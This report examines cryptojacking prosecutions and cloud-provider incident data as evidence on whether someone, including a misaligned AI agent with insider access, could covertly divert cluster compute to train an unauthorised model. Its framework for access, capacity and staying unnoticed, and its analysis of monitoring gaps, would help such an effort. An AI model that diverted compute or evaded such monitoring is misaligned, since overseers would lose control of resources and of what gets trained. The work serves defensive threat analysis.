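# Cryptojacking and Hijacked Cloud GPUs as Evidence on the Covert Seizure of AI Training Compute

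## What it means to steal computing power

Cryptojacking is the use of someone else's computers, without permission, to mine cryptocurrency. The thief keeps the coins, while the victim pays for the electricity and puts up with slower machines. *SoK* (Tekiner, Acar and colleagues, 2021), a survey that draws on 45 major attacks, describes miners hidden in web pages, routers, copies of video-conferencing software and the servers of the US Department of Defense, and notes a shift towards stronger targets such as cloud servers. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a standard catalogue of attack techniques, treats mining as one common purpose of a wider technique, *Resource Hijacking* (2024), which covers any use of a hijacked system for "resource-intensive tasks".

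Training an AI model also takes a lot of computing power. Companies do it on clusters, which are large numbers of accelerators (chips built for parallel arithmetic, usually GPUs) joined by a fast network and managed as one system. In principle, someone could divert part of a cluster to train a model that the cluster's owner never authorised. Cryptojacking is the obvious precedent, but mining and training place very different demands on a computer, and how far the precedent applies depends on those differences.

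### How mining turns computation into money

A cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin records its transactions in a public ledger, the blockchain, and pays whoever adds the next block to it. To add a block, a miner puts the block's contents through a hash function, a procedure that turns any text into a random-looking number, and succeeds if the number falls below a target. Otherwise, the miner changes a filler value in the block and tries again, since no better method exists. According to *Hashpower allocation in Pay-per-Share blockchain mining pools* (Albrecher, Fouque and Goffard, 2025), a miner needs D = T_max / T tries on average, where D is the difficulty, T_max is the largest possible hash value and T is the target. The Bitcoin network makes about 800 quintillion tries a second and finds a block roughly every ten minutes.

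Each try is independent, so a miner who has failed a billion times is no closer to winning than one who has just started, and loses no progress by stopping. A machine that makes h tries a second wins h/D blocks a second on average, where D is the average number of tries needed to win a block. The rates of separate machines add up, so a thousand hijacked computers in a thousand offices earn as much as they would in one room.

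Since a single miner may wait years for a block, most miners join a pool, which also pays for tries that come close to winning one. Bitcoin Optech, a reference site on Bitcoin technology, gives an example in which one try in a hundred wins a block and one in ten counts as a "share". In that example, a simple pool pays a tenth of the block reward for each share. A thief who joins a pool therefore gets a steady income.

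A mining pool and a miner exchange very little data. According to Bitcoin Optech, the pool's description of a job takes under 200 bytes, and the reply is about the same size. Stratum V2's *SV2 in Detail* gives an average message size of about 100 bytes in the older protocol and 48 in the newer one. For *CryptoCatch*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) recorded the traffic of working miners, including one mining Ravencoin that exchanged 81,024 packets in a little over four days, or about 13 a minute. A slow office connection can carry this traffic, and the miner needs no data beyond the job description.

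The thief can also use many types of machine. Ordinary computers earn almost nothing mining Bitcoin because they compete with purpose-built chips, but other coins suit other hardware. Monero's mining algorithm, RandomX, favours general-purpose processors over specialised chips and GPUs, according to *State of the Art Proof-of-Work* (2019), a review of RandomX by the security firm Trail of Bits. Tekiner and colleagues add that Monero hides who paid whom, which makes it more attractive to criminals. According to Monero's documentation, the network pays out 0.6 coins every two minutes, so all its miners, honest or not, share about 432 coins a day. A thief with GPUs can mine offshoots of Ethereum. Ethereum itself ended mining in 2022, but Shi and colleagues could still mine three related coins.

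Stealing computing power is worthwhile because the thief avoids most of the cost of mining. Albrecher and colleagues give the example of a small Bitcoin operation in France with 800 specialised machines. Electricity, rent and wages come to about €320,000 a month, while the expected income is a little over €50,000. In their notation, an honest miner needs λb > c, where λ is the rate of winning blocks, b the reward and c the running cost. A thief shifts nearly all of c onto the victim, so almost any income is profit. Tekiner and colleagues point out that this income is proportional to the time the miner runs undetected, which gives the thief a reason to avoid notice. MITRE considers the technique hard to prevent because it abuses ordinary features of a system, where a miner runs like any other demanding program.

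### What a training run does on a cluster

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a working cluster in unusual detail. Lablup makes software for managing clusters. This one had 63 machines with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs each, or 504 GPUs in all. Sixty of the machines trained Solar Open, a language model with 102 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and the other three were spares.

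Training adjusts those numbers by repeating one step very many times. In each step, every accelerator runs its own portion of text through the model, which predicts what comes next. The software compares the predictions with the real text and works backwards to find how each parameter should change to reduce the error. These proposed changes are called gradients. The accelerators then exchange and combine their gradients, update the model and begin the next step. In the main phase of the Solar Open run, each accelerator handled 28 passages at a time, so a step covered 13,440 passages. The model and its working data were so large that the 60 machines held only six copies, each spread over ten machines.

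Unlike mining, training requires accelerators to exchange and combine their results as they work. *Mycroft* (2025), a paper on tracing faults in training jobs, reports that GPUs exchange gigabytes of data within hundreds of milliseconds. Each machine in Lablup's cluster had links to the others that could carry 400 gigabytes a second. Because every accelerator needs the combined result before it can continue, one slow machine delays all the others. The scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines, therefore either gave a job all 60 machines at once or made it wait. Lablup's cluster is small by current standards. *MCCL* (2026) describes training runs that use more than 10,000 accelerators for weeks or months, and several companies racing to deploy clusters of over 100,000. At any of these sizes, a single failed component can halt the whole job.

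Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and the state of its training, so that the job can resume after a failure. Solar Open's main training phase saved one about every two and a quarter hours, at some 20 gigabytes per machine. Over 55 days the cluster's stored data grew by about 510 terabytes, mostly from checkpoints. The saves were visible in the telemetry, the readings that machines report about themselves, because GPU activity dipped and traffic to storage jumped each time. Cryptocurrency mining software has no training state to save, so it doesn't produce this regular pattern.

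Inference means using a model to answer requests. It needs the forward pass but no gradients, and requests do not depend on each other, so copies of a model can run far apart. In that respect inference is closer to mining than to training, though one copy of a large model may still need several well-connected accelerators.

Training and inference have become harder to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Producing the attempts is inference. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, found that it took 49% of the time of a training step on one workload and 58% on another with longer reasoning, using the same software that serves customers. *ReFlow* (2026) describes systems that run the attempts and the updates on separate groups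 of accelerators. A group of machines that does only inference could therefore be half of a training run, and an owner who watches only for the heavy traffic from exchanging gradients would miss that half.

### Who might divert capacity

An outside intruder breaks in with a stolen password or through a software flaw, and can then use whatever the compromised account or machine can reach. A fraudulent customer opens an account with a cloud provider under a false name or with someone else's card, and runs machines until the provider notices or the account reaches its service quota, the limit on how many machines it may start. This difference affects how the theft is discovered, because an intruder usually leaves a legitimate customer with an unexpected bill, while a fraudulent customer leaves the provider with an unpaid one.

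Insiders have permission to use their employer's machines, but not to mine cryptocurrency on them. Shi and colleagues treat such mining as a separate risk from outside attack, and Tekiner and colleagues mention scientists at a Russian nuclear weapons centre who were arrested for it.

An AI agent, a model that acts through software tools with some independence, may be in much the same position as an employee. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) applies the US government's definition of insider risk to AI models. The definition covers harm done through authorised access, including "loss or degradation of departmental resources or capabilities", and does not require malice. The paper argues that models with privileged access fit this definition, but concedes that a model that behaves badly in a contrived test will not necessarily do so in use. According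 to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), models that automate AI research will need access to the company's code, its training infrastructure and computing power for experiments. The paper's three main categories of harm are sabotage of research, catastrophic misuse and theft of the model. Diverted computing power is not among them, although it could be used for any of the three.

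### Four tests for a covert training run

Whoever attempts it, an unauthorised training run on someone else's cluster has to pass four tests.

1. Access. The person or agent must be able to start work on the accelerators. Insiders and AI agents may have this from the outset, while outsiders have to obtain it.
2. Capacity. They must hold enough accelerators for enough time. The unit is the accelerator-hour, one accelerator in use for one hour. The 480 accelerators that trained Solar Open, held for the 55 days of Lablup's readings, come to about 634,000.
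3. Useful training. The accelerators must work together well enough to produce a model worth having. This is hard even for the rightful owners. Lablup's cluster showed no major fault in tests on a few machines, but at 60 machines the job took more than eight hours just to start, until specialists in storage, hardware, infrastructure and model development found the cause together.
4. Staying unnoticed. The dwell time, from the start of unauthorised use to its discovery, must be at least as long as the run.

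Most mining cases provide evidence about how attackers gain access and stay unnoticed, and some provide evidence about how much capacity they can seize. They don't show whether stolen capacity can support useful training, because a miner can use scattered accelerator-hours that a training run cannot. A miner earns about as much from a thousand accelerators for an hour as from one accelerator for six weeks.

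A thief can also trade capacity against dwell time. A run that needs 600,000 accelerator-hours takes 50 days on 500 accelerators, or five days on 5,000 if the larger run is equally efficient. Finishing sooner leaves less time for discovery, but it requires taking a larger share of the cluster, which is presumably more conspicuous.

It is not obvious how noticeable a diversion of computing power would be. Lablup's machines reported about 751 metrics every 30 seconds, yet operators found machines that had merely slowed down only after noticing that some sessions ran slower than others. The metrics did not include the speed of each training step. Diverting part of each machine's computing power might look much like that kind of slowdown.

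### What public cases leave out

Almost everything known about stolen computing power comes from thefts that somebody discovered, and these can be unrepresentative. Suppose that in one year 100 companies each have computing power stolen by a different thief. The companies catch 36 of the 40 careless thieves but only four of the 60 careful ones. Ten of the 40 companies that catch a thief report it publicly, and nine of those reports are about a careless thief. Most of the thieves are careful and 60 of the 100 are never caught, but someone who read only the ten reports would conclude that most thieves are careless and that companies tend to catch them.

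Now suppose there were 600 careful thieves, with still only four caught.

| | 100 thefts | 640 thefts |
|---|---|---|
| Careless thieves, of whom caught | 40, 36 | 40, 36 |
| Careful thieves, of whom caught | 60, 4 | 600, 4 |
| Public reports | 10 | 10 |
| Thefts that nobody discovered | 60% | 94% |

The ten public reports are identical. Their number equals the number of thefts multiplied by the share discovered and the share of discoveries made public, and we cannot separate these three factors using the reports alone.

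Even knowing the total number of thefts would not help much in estimating how many thieves are careless. If there had been 100 thefts, and nine of the ten reported ones were by careless thieves, the number of careless thefts could be anywhere from 9 to 99, because the 90 unreported thefts could be of either kind. The range widens as the unreported share grows. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends such bounds for databases of AI incidents, which favour conspicuous events.

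Researchers who study data breaches face the same gap. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023) uses the term "reporting propensity" for the ratio of reported breaches to actual ones. *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* (2026) cites an estimate that only about 3% of cyber incidents become public, with a bias by revenue, industry and type of incident. The share for stolen computing power could be much higher or lower. *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents* (Sangari, 2022) notes that many incidents become public months or years late, such as a 2014 breach at the hotel company Marriott that became public in 2018. Counts for recent years are therefore too low, and an apparent decline may only reflect late reports.

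Public cases are good evidence of what can happen. One theft that ran for a year before discovery shows that a theft can go undetected for that long. The average time to discovery in public cases is much weaker evidence of how long thefts usually last, because it leaves out every theft that is still running or that ended unnoticed. Measuring how often owners miss unauthorised work requires knowing how much of it there was to find, which in practice means planting some as a test.

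## What prosecutions and official investigations show

### The Parks case

In 2021 Charles O. Parks III, of Omaha, Nebraska, took more than $3.5 million worth of computing power from two cloud providers and used it to mine nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2024, and in August 2025 a federal judge in Brooklyn sentenced him to a year and a day in prison. The fullest official account is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*, issued the day he was sentenced.

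Parks got his computing power by deceiving cloud providers, without breaking into any systems. Between January and August 2021 he opened numerous accounts under various names, companies and email addresses, including addresses at the domains of two firms he ran, MultiMillionaire LLC and CP3O LLC. Cloud providers usually give new customers a low service quota, so he had to persuade them to raise it. He told one provider that he was building "a global online training company" and wanted to serve 10,000 students at once, though neither the company nor the students existed. The providers raised his privileges, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Nebraska Man Pleads Guilty in Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Case* adds that they let him defer his bills.

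The higher level of service included GPUs, according to SecurityWeek's *Cryptojacker Arrested, Charged for Defrauding Cloud Providers of $3.5 Million*. BleepingComputer reporter Toulas quotes the indictment's allegation that Parks launched "tens of thousands" of GPU instances (virtual machines rented by the hour) at one provider. The figure counts every machine he started over eight months, and he may have run far fewer at any one time. If he launched 20,000 and the whole $3.5 million went on them, each cost about $175, which would buy less than 60 hours at an illustrative price of $3 an hour.

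The indictment does not name the providers, but Data Center Dynamics' *Nebraska man indicted for defrauding two cloud providers in cryptojacking scheme* points out that the descriptions fit Amazon, which lost $2.5 million, and Microsoft, which lost over $969,000.

Both providers asked Parks about "questionable data usage" and his growing unpaid balances, but he put them off. One also suspended him. Reddick reports in *Nebraska man allegedly defrauded cloud providers of millions via cryptojacking* that Parks set up five accounts at one company and twice began using a new one within a day of losing the last for "nonpayment and fraudulent activity". The scheme lasted up to eight months, but each account probably lasted a much shorter time. If the five accounts ran one after another for the whole period, they averaged about seven weeks each.

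The scheme took very little labour. In a 2022 YouTube video, Parks boasted of spending the first ten days of the year writing a "crypto script" and not working for the rest of it. The judge ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes-Benz.

The case is a poor model for a covert training run in one respect. The providers metered Parks's use of their machines so they could bill him. He misled them about who he was, what the machines were for and whether he would pay. Someone diverting part of a company's own cluster would have to hide the use itself or pass it off as approved work.

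### Other thefts of cloud capacity

Ho Jun Jia, a Singaporean, had run a similar fraud three years before Parks. He used the stolen identity of Marc Merrill, a co-founder of Riot Games, to open an account with Amazon Web Services (AWS). The Star's *S'porean jailed for using identities of two, including Riot Games co-founder* (2022) reports that he bought about $5.2 million of service from AWS between November 2017 and January 2018, and about $250,000 from Google. His AWS use alone came to more than $1.7 million a month, roughly four times what Parks took from both of his providers together. Ho was briefly one of AWS's largest users by volume of data, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Citizen of Singapore indicted in scheme to steal cloud computing power*, which announced American charges against him in October 2019.

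AWS evidently mistook Ho, one of its heaviest users, for a customer who was slow to pay. It kept serving him after he left a $1.8 million bill unpaid, and Merrill's own financial staff paid some of the charges before anyone recognised the fraud. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Crime Files* (2024), AWS suspended the account in January 2018, after "Merrill" had failed to answer repeated emails asking for payment. A Singapore court later sentenced Ho to ten years in jail. He had also tried the same scheme on AWS under another man's name, but obtained only $21 worth of service. The published accounts don't explain the difference, though a check may have stopped him early.

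Ukrainian police arrested a man in Mykolaiv on 9 January 2024 for alleged cryptojacking. Police allege that from 2021 he broke into 1,500 accounts at a subsidiary of one of the world's largest e-commerce companies and used them to gain further access, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Cybercriminal behind multi-million-dollar cryptojacking operation arrested in Ukraine* (2024). Constantinescu (2024), in *Cryptojacking Mastermind Accused of Illegally Mining Over $2 Million Arrested in Ukraine*, reports that he allegedly created a million virtual servers. Europol, the European Union's police agency, put his takings at over $2 million in an announcement reprinted by IEU Monitoring (2024). If both figures are right, each server earned about two dollars on average, so most must have been small or short-lived.

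A cloud provider brought the case to Europol in January 2023, according to SecurityWeek's *Hacker Behind $2 Million Cryptocurrency Mining Scheme Arrested in Ukraine*. That was at least a year after the break-ins began and a year before the arrest. OCCRP's *Ukrainian Police Arrest Cryptojacking Hacker* (2024) reports that the mining took place over the previous two years, which suggests that it continued after the provider contacted Europol. This account is based on police allegations.

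In a much smaller American case, Joshua Paul Armbrust resigned from Digital River, an e-commerce company in Minnesota, in February 2020. Ten months later he began using the company's AWS account to mine Ether, Ethereum's currency, and he continued on and off until May 2021. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Minnesota Man Pleads Guilty in “Cryptojacking” Scheme* (2025) puts the cost to the company at over $45,000 and Armbrust's proceeds at over $7,000. Digital River was solvent and bore the cost, so AWS had no unpaid balance to collect. Spread over six months, the extra charge came to about $7,500 a month, which a large company could plausibly overlook. The release does not mention how anyone noticed the mining.

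### Staff and intruders on research supercomputers

A research supercomputer resembles an AI company's cluster more than a rented cloud account does, because many people share it, a scheduler allocates the time, and most users don't pay by the hour. In March 2014, the US National Science Foundation's Office of Inspector General reported that a researcher had used over $150,000 worth of supercomputer time at two universities to mine bitcoins worth between $8,000 and $10,000. The office gave no dates for the mining and said only that it had "received reports" of it. The researcher lost access to all supercomputers funded by the foundation, which also suspended him from receiving funding from any federal agency.

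He said in his defence that he had been running tests. Both universities said they had not authorised any, and noted that he had worked remotely and might have tried to conceal what he was doing. On a research machine, testing is a believable explanation for almost any heavy job, including a training run. The universities could reject it because they knew what they had approved. An AI company whose staff start experiments without separate approval would find it harder to rule out.

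The Russian scientists mentioned earlier worked at the nuclear weapons centre in Sarov, a closed city. The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Scientist Jailed for Mining Bitcoins at Secret Lab* (2019), drawing on court materials quoted by Interfax, reports that they mined between May and September 2017, mostly at night and on unused computers, and puts the damage at $17,700. One man received three years and three months in a penal colony, another a four-year suspended sentence, and a third a $7,000 fine.

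Reports differ on which machines the miners used. The Moscow Times describes a supercomputer, while Meduza's *Russian nuclear research employee sentenced to three years for mining cryptocurrencies* (2019) cites the court's press service and describes idle work computers on the institute's local network. The institute had admitted only to "an attempt at unauthorized use" of its equipment, in a statement quoted in The Moscow Times' *Russia Busts Crypto Miners at Secret Nuclear Weapons Lab*.

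According to Nextgov's *Russian Nuclear Scientists Were Arrested for Using a Supercomputer to Mine Bitcoin* (2018), the centre caught the engineers after they connected a normally offline supercomputer to the internet. They had already used idle machines at night for several months, apparently without anyone objecting. Mining needs an internet connection, but a training run could proceed without one if its data were already in the building.

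Outsiders have also broken into research supercomputers. In May 2020, centres in Britain, Germany and Switzerland closed their machines to users after intruders got in with stolen login details. One of the machines was ARCHER, then the UK's national supercomputer, in Edinburgh. The security team of EGI, a federation of European research computing centres, warned that month that a group was moving from one academic site to another to mine cryptocurrency. It also described a second group whose purpose it did not know. EGI issued the notices to help other centres recognise the intruders, and did not estimate how much machine time they had used. The episode is therefore better evidence of how intruders gain access than of how much computing capacity they can seize. Login details stolen at one centre opened machines at others because researchers often hold accounts at several.

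### What a stolen dollar earned

Parks mined a little over $970,000 with about $3.5 million of capacity, or 28 cents for each dollar taken. Ordinary cryptojacking seems to yield far less per dollar. Lang (2022), in *The Real Cost of Cryptomining*, studied TeamTNT, a group (possibly one man) that broke into badly secured cloud servers. Lang's employer, the security company Sysdig, traced about 40 coins of Monero, worth some $8,100, to TeamTNT's wallets. Its researchers then tried mining on various AWS machines and found that one coin cost about $11,000 in machine time. At that price, 40 coins cost around $430,000, which is the headline loss in Sysdig's *2022 Cloud-Native Threat Report* (2022). That figure is an estimate, since nobody added up the victims' actual bills, but it implies that TeamTNT earned $1 for every $53 its victims paid, or just under two cents per dollar.

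Ho sold 203 of his 1,468 Ether for about S$350,000, or roughly S$1,720 each. At that price, all 1,468 were worth about S$2.5 million, compared with S$7.5 million for the services.

| Case | Capacity taken | Value mined | Return per dollar | Coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, 2017–18 | S$7.5 million | S$2.5 million, at his sale price | 34 cents | Mainly Ether |
| Parks, 2021 | $3.5 million | $970,000 | 28 cents | Ether, Litecoin, Monero |
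| Armbrust, 2020–21 | $45,000 | $7,000 | 16 cents | Ether |
| NSF researcher, reported 2014 | $150,000 | $8,000–10,000 | 5–7 cents | Bitcoin |
| TeamTNT (Sysdig's estimate) | $430,000 | $8,100 | 2 cents | Monero |

Hardware probably explains much of the spread in returns. Lang notes that most cloud machines have no GPU and that mining with GPUs pays better. The three best returns came wholly or partly from Ether, which GPUs mined well, while TeamTNT mined Monero on general-purpose processors. Coin prices also varied widely between these cases, so a gap like the one between Ho's and Parks's returns may mean very little.

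When mining returns are low, the value of the coins understates how much computing capacity was stolen. In the Ukrainian case, the coins were worth about $2 million, but there is no figure for the capacity. Mining that amount would have taken about $7 million of machine time at Parks's rate of return, and over $100 million at TeamTNT's. Capacity is the figure that matters for a covert training run, because a thief who wants the computation does not lose 72 cents on the dollar, as Parks did, by turning it into coins.

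At these rates, nobody who paid full price for a cloud machine could profit from mining on it, so cloud providers can infer that a customer who mines at scale is probably not planning to pay or is using someone else's account. Training a model doesn't raise the same suspicion, because it is one of the main reasons honest customers rent GPUs.

### What providers' checks would have caught

An identity check compares the name, payment card and company that a customer gives with outside records. Parks might have passed one at first, since he operated the two companies whose email addresses he used. Ho's details were also real, though they belonged to Merrill. Comparing each new account with those already suspended would have been more useful against Parks, who twice came back within a day. That check would have needed a shared detail, such as a card, device or company, and the Justice Department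 didn't say in its releases what his accounts had in common.

Credit limits work even when the provider doesn't know who the customer is. Cloud companies commonly let customers use machines first and pay later, so the most they can lose is the customer's daily spending multiplied by the number of days before they cut off service. Parks took about $14,000 worth a day on average. If each provider had stopped any unproven account once it owed $10,000, he would have needed about 350 accounts to take $3.5 million. Providers have a commercial reason to allow more credit than this, because a young company that suddenly needs many GPUs may become a very good customer. Parks and Ho both presented themselves as that kind of customer, and both got deferred billing.

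In a usage review, a provider checks whether the machines are doing what the customer said they would do. Parks's claim about 10,000 students was easy to test in principle, because an online school has students connecting to it all day, while a mining machine has hardly any traffic but stays busy around the clock. His providers did question him, but they apparently let the machines run while they waited for answers, at least for a time. A rule that suspended service until the customer answered would have hindered Parks more than any improvement in detection.

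These checks would be less effective against someone who wanted to train a model. A fraudulent customer could truthfully describe the work as AI training and pass the usage review, leaving only identity and credit checks to stop the fraud. Those checks would not help against an insider, or an AI agent with an employee's access, because the company already knows who the user is and sends no bill. Some companies do charge each team for the computing it uses, and a team leader there could question an unexpected charge, as AWS's payment department did with Ho.

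The US government has considered making identity checks compulsory. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The department had not made the rule final by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reporting requirement. The January 2021 order that had called for the identity checks remained in place. The rule would not have covered Parks, an American in Nebraska, even if it had been in force. Ho was a foreigner posing as a Californian, so a provider would have had to discover that he was foreign before it knew that the rule applied.

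### What the court record leaves open

Court cases are strongest on money, dates and intent. Parks admitted to fraud, which rules out innocent explanations, such as a forgotten test or a misconfigured program, that often remain possible in a company's account of an incident. But the U.S. Department of Justice's *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024) lists three kinds of charge, and he pleaded guilty to only one. Details such as the five accounts come from the indictment and were never tested at trial. The court had not yet set the amount of restitution when it sentenced him. Dates can also differ between sources. Ho mined from October 2017 to February 2018 according to the American indictment, but from November to March according to the Singapore police.

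Fraud cases depend on deceit and loss, so prosecutors had little reason to specify which GPUs Parks used, how many he ran at once or how well they were connected. Without those facts, anyone converting his $3.5 million into training compute has to assume a price per accelerator-hour. The releases also omit when an alarm first went off at each provider and how long staff took to act on it. Without that information, it is unclear whether a provider missed the fraud or noticed it and didn't respond.

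Parks and Ho both ran up large unpaid bills, which gave the providers a reason to look, and both sold coins for ordinary money, which left financial records for investigators. A covert training run need not leave either trail, because an insider who trained a model and kept it would have no unpaid bills and no coins to sell.

Prosecutions are also slow. Parks stopped in August 2021, and prosecutors unsealed the indictment two years and eight months later. The gap for Ho was more than a year and a half. At that pace, a theft of AI capacity that ended in December 2026 would reach a public court between the summer of 2028 and the summer of 2029, if anyone noticed it. The lack of such prosecutions today is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

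## What cloud providers report about hijacked accounts

Cloud providers publish much sooner than courts do. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes a campaign that was still running at the time of writing. From 2 November 2025, intruders used stolen login details to enter customers' accounts and start machines that mined cryptocurrency at the customers' expense. These accounts already had higher service quotas, so the intruders did not have to open accounts and persuade a provider to raise the quota, as Parks did.

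### The Amazon campaign of November 2025

The stolen login details gave the intruders nearly full administrator access, so they did not need to find a flaw in AWS's systems. They checked how many machines each account could start and had miners running within ten minutes of logging in. AWS found signs of automated scripts throughout the attack. Besides ordinary servers, the intruders requested machines with GPUs and machine learning chips. One type on their list has eight Nvidia A100s, a chip that many companies used to train large models in the early 2020s. The intruders also made the machines harder for their victims to delete.

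AWS's security engineers noticed the campaign when they saw similar behaviour in several customers' accounts. Within a single account, the warning signs included a login from an unusual place, requests that the account's users did not normally make, and contact with the internet addresses of mining pools. Legitimate use can produce some of these signs; for example, an employee who starts a new project while travelling might produce the first two.

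A provider can reduce false alarms by waiting for several signs to coincide. Suppose each of the three signs appears by chance in one in 100 innocent accounts on any given day. A provider with a million customers would then get 10,000 false alarms a day from each sign alone. If the signs were independent, all three would coincide in one account in a million, or about one false alarm a day. They aren't fully independent, as the example of the travelling employee shows, so the real reduction is smaller, though probably still large.

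Only the provider can see when the same pattern appears in the accounts of unrelated customers, which is further evidence of an attack. A company that runs its own cluster has no other customers' accounts to compare with its own. If someone diverted part of that cluster, the company would have to recognise this from its own records.

AWS credits GuardDuty, a security service it sells, with detecting the attack and calls it "highly effective" at every stage. AWS released one of the features it praises, which combines signals from groups of machines, in December 2025, a month after the campaign began, so that feature cannot have caught the first intrusions. AWS says it alerted customers "quickly" but doesn't say how long the alerts took. It also gives no false-alarm rate, no estimate of how many intrusions GuardDuty missed, and no figure for how long the miners ran before customers stopped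 them.

### What the intruders asked for and what they got

The intruders requested 280 machines, 20 in each of 14 groups. They also gave each group a ceiling of 999, but the combined ceiling of 13,986 should not be read as the number of machines stolen. A group of this kind starts with the requested number and grows towards its ceiling only if its owner, or a rule the owner has set, expands it. Setting a high ceiling is free and doesn't show how many machines an account can supply.

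Even the 280 machines were only a request, limited by each account's service quotas, which usually apply separately to each family of machines and each geographic region. If an account's quotas leave room for 60 more machines, a request for either 280 or 13,986 produces 60. After the groups had used up the quota available to them, the intruders started more machines directly to use what was left, which suggests that the quotas were what limited them.

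AWS doesn't report how many machines or accounts were affected. It reports over 100,000 downloads of the software package the intruders used for some of the mining, but one machine can download a package many times, so this is not a count of mining machines.

On generous assumptions, the intruders might have obtained substantial training capacity. If half of the 280 machines had eight accelerators each, and the quotas allowed all of them, the intruders would have had 1,120 accelerators, enough to supply the 634,000 accelerator-hours of the Solar Open run in about 24 days. However, the groups that requested GPUs used spot capacity, which is spare capacity that AWS sells at a discount and can take back at short notice. Losing a machine matters little to a miner, but a training job usually has to go back to its last checkpoint.

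### What Google's figures cover

Google has published figures on intrusions in its cloud since 2021 in its Threat Horizons reports. The *Threat Horizons Executive Snapshot* (2021) examined 50 compromised machines and found that intruders had used 86% of them for mining. According to ITPro's *Hacked Google Cloud Platform instances are riddled with cryptominers* (2021), intruders had mining software on the machine within 22 seconds of the break-in in 58% of cases. The share of mining was lower in the *H1 2024 Threat Horizons Report* (2024) and again in the *H2 2024 Threat Horizons Report* (2024). The *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H2 2025* (2025) and *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) concentrate on how intruders got in.

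| Period covered | Share used for mining | Most common way in |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 86% | Weak or missing passwords, about half |
| 2023 | 65.4% | Weak or missing passwords, 51.1% |
| First half of 2024 | 58.8% | Weak or missing credentials, 47.2% |
| First half of 2025 | – | Weak or missing credentials, 47.1% |
| Second half of 2025 | – | Flaws in customers' software, 44.5% |

The decline after 2023 may be due to chance. Google Cloud did not give the sample size for the first half of 2024, but every percentage in its breakdown of intruders' aims fits a sample of 17 intrusions, or a multiple of 17. If there were 17, ten of them involved mining, and one more would have raised the share to 64.7%, close to the 65% that Google reported for the previous half-year. The fall from 86% in 2021 is less likely to be chance, but the 2021 figure counted machines, while the 2024 figure counted intrusions,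 each of which can involve many machines.

The 58.8% appears to be the latest share of mining that Google has published. Google Cloud still cites the H1 2026 edition in its current guidance on mining attacks. That edition breaks down intruders' aims, but for a different set of cases, which Mandiant, Google's investigations business, handled across several companies' clouds. Data theft was the aim in 73% of those cases, and the breakdown has no category for mining. Another 5% involved hijacked resources, which in Mandiant's examples meant using a victim's services to send or host fraudulent messages.

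Attackers still mine cryptocurrency on hijacked machines. The same edition reports that mining software appeared on victims' machines about 48 hours after a serious flaw was disclosed in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Mining is likely to be rare among Mandiant's cases even if it is common elsewhere, because companies that call in Mandiant have probably suffered something worse than the loss of machine time.

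The figures on how intruders got in also changed sharply. In the second half of 2025, flaws in software that customers had installed accounted for 44.5% of intrusions, weak or missing credentials for 27.2%, and misconfiguration for 21.0%. Google Cloud compares the 44.5% with 2.9% six months earlier, but the new figure combines two categories of software flaw that the earlier edition listed separately, at 2.9% each. The comparable earlier figure is therefore nearly 6%, and the increase is still very large.

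Google suggests that its stronger default protections may have pushed intruders away from weak credentials, whose share of incidents fell from 47.1% to 27.2%. The drop doesn't establish this, because the number of such incidents may have risen. The percentages are consistent with samples of 34 and 81 incidents, and if those are the true sizes, incidents involving weak credentials rose from 16 to 22. Google also warns that its data covers only part of the activity it observed and may not represent all its customers.

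### Microsoft's figures from 2023

In 2023, Microsoft reported that cryptojacking had cost organisations it observed more than $300,000 in computing fees, but did not make clear whether this was one victim's bill or several. At the illustrative price of $3 an accelerator-hour, $300,000 buys 100,000 accelerator-hours, or about a sixth of what Solar Open took. This fraction overstates the stolen computing power, because the GPUs thieves could get in 2023 were several times slower than Lablup's.

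The attackers Microsoft described preferred Nvidia's T4, V100 and A100 chips. The A100 was the best of the three for both mining and AI training, and it mined roughly seven times as fast as the T4. Thieves who wanted to mine therefore sought some of the same machines as AI developers, at least while coins suited to GPUs were worth mining.

One attacker started machines in region after region, across several hijacked subscriptions, and finished within three hours. Microsoft's analysts could recognise this attacker because the automated requests looked nothing like the customers' usual behaviour. The user accounts had never started a machine before, and the organisation had never used GPUs or operated in some of the regions. Other attackers revealed themselves by hitting quotas, which produced a sudden series of failed requests for different types of machine.

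Microsoft found that attackers sometimes obtained quota increases up to a month before using them. Requesting an increase is risky for an intruder because the provider reviews the request and may require a support ticket. But the request produces no mining traffic or unusual bill, so an owner who looked only for stolen computation would have seen nothing during that month.

### Quotas, alerts and the division of responsibility

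A service quota limits the damage an intruder can do, even if nobody notices the intrusion. Microsoft therefore advises customers to give up unused quota. If a company normally runs ten GPU machines but has a quota of 500, a thief could start the other 490 without anyone's approval. AI companies can't easily follow this advice, because their legitimate use may jump from one week to the next. A company that owns its cluster has no provider to set a quota, although its scheduler can cap what each team uses.

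Behavioural alerts compare a user's current activity with the past activity of that user or the whole organisation. Google advises customers to watch for sudden spikes in new machines, and Microsoft offers an alert for the mass creation of GPU machines. These alerts work well at a retailer that has never rented a GPU. They are less useful at an AI company, where somebody starts a large GPU job every day and a new employee doing so for the first time is probably doing legitimate work.

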